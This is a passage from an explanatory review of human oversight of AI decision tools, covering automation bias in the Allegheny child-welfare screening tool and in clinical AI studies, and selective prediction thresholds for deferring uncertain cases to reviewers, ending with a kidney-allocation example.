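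Ignoring a wrong score has the same effect on the child as correcting it, but a screener who ignores the score has no reason to tell the county that the tool is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs behind the score, which implies that staff did not detect it. Staff could therefore have prevented harm in hundreds of cases without discovering the fault.

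The mandatory label was harder to ignore. Fogliato and colleagues report a slight tendency toward automation bias when it was wrong. They estimate that the odds of a screen-in were about 20% lower when the label was wrongly missing and about twice as high when it wrongly appeared, though the second estimate is imprecise. The simpler comparison in the 2020 paper had found no effect from a missing label.

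### Independent access to the raw data

Whatever the staff were doing depended on information that the fault had not affected. The tool's live queries returned zeros, but the data warehouse still held the family's real history, and staff had also heard or read the allegation. A screener who opened the file could find the three earlier cases that the model had missed. Michigan's employees lacked this protection because the roofer's file held the same averaged wages that the software had used.

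If the zeros had been in the data warehouse, Allegheny's staff would have been in much the same position as Michigan's. They would have seen an empty history beside a low score, and only the caller could have contradicted it. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors therefore has to check where the reviewers' information comes from, as well as whether they have any.

Reviewers also need time and skill. Allegheny's staff had learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. They may well do worse, and even experience does not always help, as with the physicians who failed to notice that an AI was getting worse at classifying heart sounds. Hotline screeners also had little chance to learn from their work. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool, screeners did not normally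 find out what happened to the families they had assessed, and the county could not tell whether a screener had looked at the data at all.

Showing more on the screen might not have solved the problem. With a list of inputs, a screener who remembered the family's history could have noticed the zeros. But staff could also have taken the list for an adequate summary and opened the original file less often, which would have made omission errors more likely.

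The tool has changed since the study in ways that could affect the result. It now shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number for families at the top of the scale. In November 2018, the county also introduced a low-risk notice that recommends screening out the call. This notice applies when every score in the household is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven. Staff can override it without a supervisor's approval. A fault that erased a family's history, which could produce a low score in 2017, could now also trigger the recommendation to screen out the call.

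### Racial disparities and the county's replies

Cheng and colleagues also estimated what the tool would have done under full automation. They assumed that it would screen in, or select for investigation, every call scored 15 or higher, which gave an overall screen-in rate close to the real one. On the corrected data, the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children for investigation, compared with 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The cut-off of 15 produced one of the largest gaps of any they tried, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off.

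Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, called this a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool. She told the Associated Press that Allegheny would never let the tool decide alone and doubted that any county would. She is right that the figures don't describe Allegheny's practice, but they do show how much the outcome depends on the people full automation would remove.

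Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compare staff with the tool to staff without it. They analysed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, nearly all of them about neglect. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. The share of referrals that staff screened out but that led to a foster-care placement within six months also fell, from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. In earlier studies, Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on disparities compared with the period before the tool, and the developers found no statistically significant effect in an unpublished analysis that the county gave to the Associated Press in 2022.

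These results are compatible, because people using the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the tool would alone and more equally than people did before they had it. Most of the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among the highest-risk families, where the default is to investigate and a screen-out needs a supervisor's approval. This complicates the case for easy overrides. The approval requirement made staff slower to reject a wrong label, but it also seems to have stopped them from screening out some children who were in danger.

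The default also lets the tool's racial disparities affect decisions. The ACLU's audit found that the household label would mark 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The ACLU also objected that the model relies on criminal-justice and behavioural-health records and on past events that families can never change. It asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published the audit.

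Families cannot help catch wrong scores, because the county does not tell them their scores. A parent would recognize the mistake if a record wrongly showed no previous cases, but would never learn that the tool had used it. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents, recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted. Dalton worries that disclosing scores could discourage parents from seeking help, since using public services leaves records that the tool may count against them. Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing a similar tool in 2022, planned to share its scores with families.

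The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (January 2023) reported that federal officials were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. A later Associated Press report described a couple with developmental disabilities whose daughter had entered foster care after they took her to hospital because she refused to eat. The couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out, but they had no score to check.

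The tool remains in use. In the current version of *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS describes the tool as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement, and says the county has helped other jurisdictions decide whether to adopt something similar.

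## Physicians classifying heart sounds with an AI that gets worse

Hotline staff in Allegheny County often made the right decision despite wrong scores caused by an accidental fault. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave physicians an AI that became less and less reliable at classifying heart sounds. The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%, and few of them noticed that the AI had deteriorated.

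### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly assigned 48 participants to two groups. They describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents who still practised under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant listened to 40 recordings through headphones and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The screen showed the patient's sex and age group, two graphs of the sound, and the AI's classification. The instructions said that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its answers by hand to control how often it was wrong.

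The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI classified nine correctly in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Half of the recordings in every block were abnormal, so by the third block the AI was no more accurate than chance. In the fourth, the researchers showed graphs from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

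One group saw the AI's classification before hearing the recording. The other group had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Requiring people to decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes them think about a case before they can accept a system's answer. The researchers expected it to reduce anchoring, in which the first piece of information people receive sways their judgement. For example, a physician who has just read "abnormal" may listen for a murmur and think they hear one. Deciding first gives the physician an independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

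### What the physicians did and noticed

The answers people gave before seeing the AI's also measured their unaided accuracy, which stayed roughly level through all four blocks, even with the mismatched graphs. The recordings had not become harder, so the fall in final accuracy came mostly from the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: a person using an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better accepting all its answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

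Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so it disagreed with participants only when their first answer was correct, and switching to its answer could only lower their scores.

That is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and scores varied widely. The gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The two groups also did about equally well over the whole session.

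Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, confidence in those first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although the answers were about as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI.

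After the session, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Participants could evidently override some wrong answers without concluding that the AI had failed, as Allegheny's staff may have done.

Counting disagreements would have revealed the decline. If a physician classified 75% of recordings correctly without help and made mistakes independently of the AI, the two would disagree on about three recordings in ten in the first block, about half in the second and third, and seven or eight in ten in the last. People listening to one sound after another are unlikely to keep count, but a computer could if physicians recorded their answers before seeing the AI's. Cognitive forcing could therefore help whoever monitors the system even if it does not help the physician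 with the current case. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers, who can track many cases at once, may be better able than busy physicians to detect a malfunction.

The laboratory task was harder than clinical work because participants could not examine the patient, check vital signs or find out whether their answers were right, but easier because they could replay each sound as often as they liked, without other patients waiting. The AI also failed completely within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault may grow slowly or come and go, which would probably make it harder to notice. The researchers found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors they could easily have missed one.

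### Earlier tests of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing had done better in an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

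When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. Cognitive forcing helped, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

Overall accuracy was about the same with cognitive forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did slightly worse with cognitive forcing when the AI was right, scoring about 67% instead of 72%. They may have become more sceptical of both right and wrong suggestions. People also caught the most errors in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that asks its staff which interface they prefer may choose the less safe one.

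*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing also failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that people who do enjoy it got most of the benefit.

In both the meal and heart-sound experiments, people under cognitive forcing agreed with the AI's wrong answers about 48% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer first, the online participants agreed with wrong answers 64% of the time, while the physicians did so 35% of the time in the last block. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but perhaps cognitive forcing helps people less if they already examine the evidence with some care.

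### What makes wrong predictions easier or harder to catch

Experience often helps physicians resist wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. If their unaided accuracy was anywhere near 82%, even they would have rated the mammograms with wrong suggestions more accurately without AI.

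Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

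In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but under time pressure the resulting estimates were 28 percentage points from the truth on average, compared with 19 without it.

Time pressure also strengthened anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. If a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 10%, the final estimate would be about 27% without the countdown and just under 25% with it, leaving aside the model's constant term. That difference could change whether the laboratory considers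 the sample suitable for sequencing.

The 7% figure understates how often people deferred to the AI when it was wrong, because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right. It may also include people who would have changed their answer after two weeks anyway. On average, the AI helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

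*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an older experiment in which 120 medical students worked through nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one medicine that the patient should not receive. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. When the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, students missed the dangerous one in 78% of scenarios (an omission error) and left out the safe one in 64% (a commission error). Interruptions and complicated cases made no clear difference to automation bias.

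The students were warned that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a reliable drug reference from the same screen, but this access to independent evidence was not enough to protect them. Similar access probably helped Allegheny's hotline staff. One difference is that the hotline staff had to deal with the caller's account whatever the score was, while the students could finish a prescription without opening the reference.

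A system that usually works well can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Seeing an obvious failure may restore people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a run of correct predictions can leave people less prepared to catch the next wrong one. The heart-sound AI also performed best in its first block.

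Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations marked on the images did not significantly reduce this loss. *AI Watchdog* reviews other experiments, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

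### Overriding correct predictions

People also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every confirmed case of severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Cardiologists working without it misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. With the AI's help, their reporting patterns changed little, especially among the most experienced. The cardiologists did work faster and agree with one another more often.

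Experience therefore seems to make people less responsive to AI in general, which helps when a mammogram suggestion is wrong but hurts when a heart-valve diagnosis is correct. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts were also generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the advice was right. The experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates, and in 29 of those the AI had corrected a mistake.

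One bad experience with an AI can have a lasting effect on a clinician's trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and cases where trust collapsed after an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. If an organisation responds to automation bias by teaching its staff to distrust the AI, the staff may miss fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct predictions.

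The law may discourage physicians from overriding an AI, even when they are right to do so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A physician who suspects that the AI is wrong would then have a personal reason to go along with it, even if the hospital officially expects independent judgement.

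### When a person and an AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. A hospital that only compares clinicians with and without an AI could therefore report an improvement and miss that the AI alone would have done better.

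The result depended heavily on whether the AI or people performed better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

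The heart-sound experiment does not fit this pattern. From the second block on, participants working alone did better than the AI, but using it made them worse. This may be because they had no way to learn that they were better than the AI. They had read that it was 96% accurate, the first block gave them little reason to doubt this, and nobody told them the correct answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the experiments in the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. A typical experiment had about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. When participants received explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone,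 by 0.31. When participants received both, combinations did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero.

None of these studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback is also hard to provide. Allegheny's screeners normally received none, and a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. Quick feedback may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

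The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better of the two working alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and results varied greatly between experiments.

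There are exceptions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o model answered 71% of questions correctly alone, and people working with it did better. A much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, also improved people's results. The analysis suggests that participants were not simply copying the models' answers.

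How people and AI divide the work may matter more than how carefully people check the AI's output. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this was a correlation. A hospital could divide diagnoses this way by hiding the AI's doubtful predictions, so that clinicians judge those cases without being anchored by its answer.

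## Withholding uncertain predictions from clinicians

Abstention withholds the model's prediction from the clinician, who still decides the case and may get it right even if the prediction was wrong. Full automation also hides wrong predictions from clinicians, but they don't see the case, so the patient gets whatever the model predicted.

Many systems automate confident predictions and withhold doubtful ones, which leaves little opportunity for automation bias. How well this works depends on whether the model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones, and on what clinicians do when the system withholds a prediction.

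### Coverage and the error rate

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of letting a model abstain to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. It gives two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the training data had different outcomes, as with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray that could be pneumonia or fluid. A case is novel if the training data contained nothing like it, as when a model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray. A low confidence score can reveal ambiguity, but a model may give a novel case a high score, so a separate filter can compare each case with the training data before the model runs. Such a filter might detect a broken sensor, but it would probably have missed the false zeros in Allegheny County, because many families there really have no history.

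*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses two measures, coverage (the share of cases that get a prediction) and risk (the average loss on those cases). If each error counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, risk is the error rate among covered cases. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients for pneumonia and would be wrong about 100 if it gave a prediction for everyone. It gives predictions for 800, of which 24 are wrong. Its coverage is 80%, and its error rate among covered cases is 3%, compared with 10% for all patients. The other 76 errors are among the 200 predictions it withheld.

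A model's error rate is hard to interpret without its coverage, the share of cases it answers, because a model can usually look accurate by answering only the easiest cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to balance the two. An organisation can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, set a maximum error rate and cover as many cases as that allows, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. A hospital with two radiologists on duty may have to fix the coverage, because they can read only a limited number of scans. In a related approach, some breast-screening programmes use risk scores to decide whether one or two readers examine each image.

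### When to automate a prediction

Putting a price on errors gives an explicit threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's error rate. If the hospital lets the prediction take effect, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a clinician reviews the case, the hospital pays *c* for the clinician's time and the clinician still gets it wrong with probability *h*, so the expected cost is *c* + *hL*. The hospital should automate when

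(1 − *p*)*L* < *c* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The expected cost of a review is then 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5. Automation has a lower expected cost only if the chance of an error is below 5%, so the hospital should automate predictions with *p* above 0.95. The expected cost of automation is 2 at *p* = 0.98 and 10 at *p* = 0.90.

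This is a version of Chow's rule. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a classifier should answer when its highest probability exceeds 1 − *c*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the cost of rejecting case *x*. Here that cost is *h* + *c*/*L*, in units of *L*.

Under this formula, less accurate reviewers justify more automation. If they were wrong 20% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.78. A higher error cost raises the threshold only slightly, because it also applies to the reviewers' mistakes. If an error cost 400, the threshold would rise to 0.965, and it could never exceed 0.97, the reviewers' own accuracy. If a hospital wants fewer errors than it can get by changing the threshold, it has to improve its reviewers or its model.

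The formula also uses one *h* for every case, although reviewers find some cases much harder than others. Learning to defer instead models how well the human would do on each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with this framing, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a method for training the predictor together with the component that decides when to defer. Suppose the model is 90% sure of each of two diagnoses, so automating either one has an expected loss of 10. Clinicians are wrong 15% of the time on the first and 1% of the time on the second, so the expected loss from review is 17 for the first and 3 for the second. The system should automate the first and defer the second, although its confidence is the same for both.

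### Confident errors

All of this requires *p* to be calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a calibrated score as one where predictions with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*. Suppose an overconfident model reports 97% confidence for 1,000 patients but is right about only 85% of them. The hospital automates all 1,000 cases and expects 30 errors, but gets 150. At the prices above, the 150 errors cost 15,000, while reviewing every case would have cost 5,000 (2,000 for the clinicians' time and 3,000 for the 30 errors they would make). No reviewer sees any of the errors, and raising the threshold to 0.96 would not change this because the reported confidence is still higher.

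In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) distinguish an "audit cost", a needless review of a correct prediction, from an "audit risk", a wrong prediction that the system does not send for review. Reviewers work through correct predictions every day but never see the wrong ones that skip review, so their complaints will tend to push an organisation towards automating more.

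Medical models are often overconfident. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found that their confidence stayed high even on a benchmark where accuracy was 22%. Additional training improved the confidence scores. At one threshold, the retrained system flagged 10.6% of cases for review, and 91.5% of the flagged answers were wrong, so reviewers would have spent little time on correct answers. But it caught only 49.8% of all errors. These figures imply that about 11% of the answers it did not flag were wrong.

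Withholding uncertain predictions can make the remaining ones worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that use hospital records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who has a condition above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model, MedFuse, scored 0.739 when no predictions were withheld, but 0.705 across a range of coverage levels (the share of predictions kept). It was often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones, particularly for rare conditions.

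The usual summary of calibration, average calibration error, did not reveal this problem. It groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If 2% of patients have a condition, a model that is 98% sure that each patient does not have it has an error of zero and misses every patient who does. When the researchers gave rare conditions more weight in training, the score with abstention rose to 0.764, but the average calibration error more than doubled. A hospital that chose between the two versions by average calibration error would have picked the one that abstained less effectively.

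For rare diseases, a model can also have too few right answers to select from. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that if a model names the right disease in 2% of cases and answers only the 10% where it is most confident, at most a fifth of those answers can be right, however good its confidence scores are. This upper limit was between 7% and 46% for eight small models. It did not constrain the frontier models, which were right in roughly 16% to 22% of rare cases.

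One remedy is to train several models that are about equally accurate and send a case to a person if the models' combined prediction is close to the decision boundary or changes when the input changes slightly. Banerjee and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped review, with a moderate increase in reviewing. They stress that the models can all agree and still be wrong. Someone has to check a random sample of the confident predictions to find those errors. In the example above, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors, when the hospital expected three.

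### What clinicians did when the AI abstained

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by simulation. They collect decisions from clinicians working alone and assume that clinicians would decide the same way when an AI abstains. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

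Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

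The first three cases had no AI scores. For the other six, an AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores, and had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean the patient was free of the condition. In three of the six cases, the AI was wrong, or mostly wrong, about at least one condition. The results below are for those conditions only.

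| Outcome | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Seeing the wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered five of those points, and the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Withholding brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. When a patient had pneumonia and the AI had wrongly scored it as unlikely, clinicians left out antibiotics about as often when they saw no score as when they saw the wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment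 in respiratory failure, so the accuracy figure could make withholding look safer than it is.

Some clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees 85 for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia can already explain the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking. The diagnoses fit the first explanation fairly well. When the AI abstained, clinicians wrongly diagnosed a condition in 21% of the patients who did not have it, compared with 28% without AI.

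The evidence for undertreatment is not conclusive. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely. Clinicians also missed more diagnoses when the AI abstained than without AI (46% and 39%), but that difference was not significant. The uncertainty ranges for missed treatments overlap, at 31–53% with the predictions withheld and 22–42% without AI. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the change.

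Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to do better when the system withheld predictions. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for those who had not used such tools. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so their experience may not be the reason. Physicians as a whole gained little from withholding. Their accuracy was 62% without AI, 52% with the wrong predictions and 54% when the system withheld them. Withholding the wrong predictions helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants much more, raising their accuracy from 48% to 61%.

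The experiment also gave abstention an advantage that no deployed system has, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, and the researchers included the correct 11% to imitate an imperfect system. A real system is unlikely to select wrong predictions this accurately for yes-or-no questions. If it could identify a set of predictions that were 89% likely to be wrong, it could give the opposite answer and be right 89% of the time. The image-question system could flag answers that were nearly all wrong because its questions had many possible answers, so ruling one out did not identify the correct one.

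A real system that withholds uncertain predictions would also withhold many correct ones that clinicians could have used. For conditions where the AI was mostly right, clinicians chose the right treatment 76% of the time without AI and 81% with its predictions. Showing a correct prediction therefore raised accuracy by about five percentage points, roughly as much as withholding a wrong one did. On these rough figures, withholding helps only if more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. The 0.95 threshold would not achieve that, since a calibrated prediction just below it is right nearly 95% of the time. A hospital could automate decisions where the AI is most confident, show clinicians the predictions in the middle, and withhold only those that are about as likely to be wrong as right.

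The results also affect *h*, the clinicians' error rate in the threshold formula. Clinicians got 38% of these difficult treatment decisions wrong without AI and 45% wrong when the AI abstained. A hospital that measures this rate before installing the system may therefore underestimate how often its clinicians will be wrong on the cases the system sends them.

### How abstention affects reviewers

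The mix of cases that reach reviewers can change their error rate too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital may want this, because a person then looks at many more of the dangerous cases, but reviewers also see a very different mix of cases from the one in the clinic.

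The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each were right 75% of the time. When 90% of the images were of one type, accuracy was about 65%, and people did worse on the common type. After a long run of "smooth" answers, they seem to have felt that a different answer was due and switched wrongly. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were not experts. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that most of the cases they receive may be of one type, which would cost a hospital very little.

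Abstention may also change how people treat the predictions they still see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on all but two, which the researchers picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

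Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld its advice. That could help with physicians who ignore correct advice, such as the cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study. However, the AI's financial advice was always sound, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts became better at recognising good advice or just more willing to follow any advice. If it was the latter, a system that withholds uncertain predictions could make clinicians more likely to accept its high-confidence errors.

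### Which kidneys should skip the queue

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak et al., 2026) applies abstention to kidney transplants. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority. If their doctors keep refusing it, the kidney deteriorates, so the organisation sometimes skips ahead to someone more likely to accept. This may save the kidney, but it is unfair to the patients who are skipped.

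The researchers' system, the Arbitrator, estimates the probability *p* that one of the first 100 patients on the list will get the kidney. They set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for skipping the queue unnecessarily. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for leaving the kidney in the queue and 0.5*p* for skipping the queue. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so the system should keep a kidney in the queue above that point and recommend skipping the queue below it.

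This formula does not account for a reviewer's time or mistakes. The Arbitrator's rules apply to groups of kidneys, such as those with a poor quality score and heavy scarring. For each group, the researchers used past data to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the share placed with a patient within 100 offers. If the whole interval is above 2/3, the rule keeps the kidney in the queue. If the whole interval is below 2/3, it recommends skipping the queue. If the interval includes 2/3, the share could be above or below it, so the Arbitrator abstains.

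The Arbitrator has two sets of rules, one from a decision tree and one from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. If only one set gives an answer, the Arbitrator uses that answer. If both abstain or they contradict each other, it defers the case. The researchers tested it on 21,574 kidneys offered in the past and counted an answer as correct if it matched whether a patient had been found for the kidney within the first 100 offers.

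| Result of the rules | Kidneys | Share of all kidneys | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
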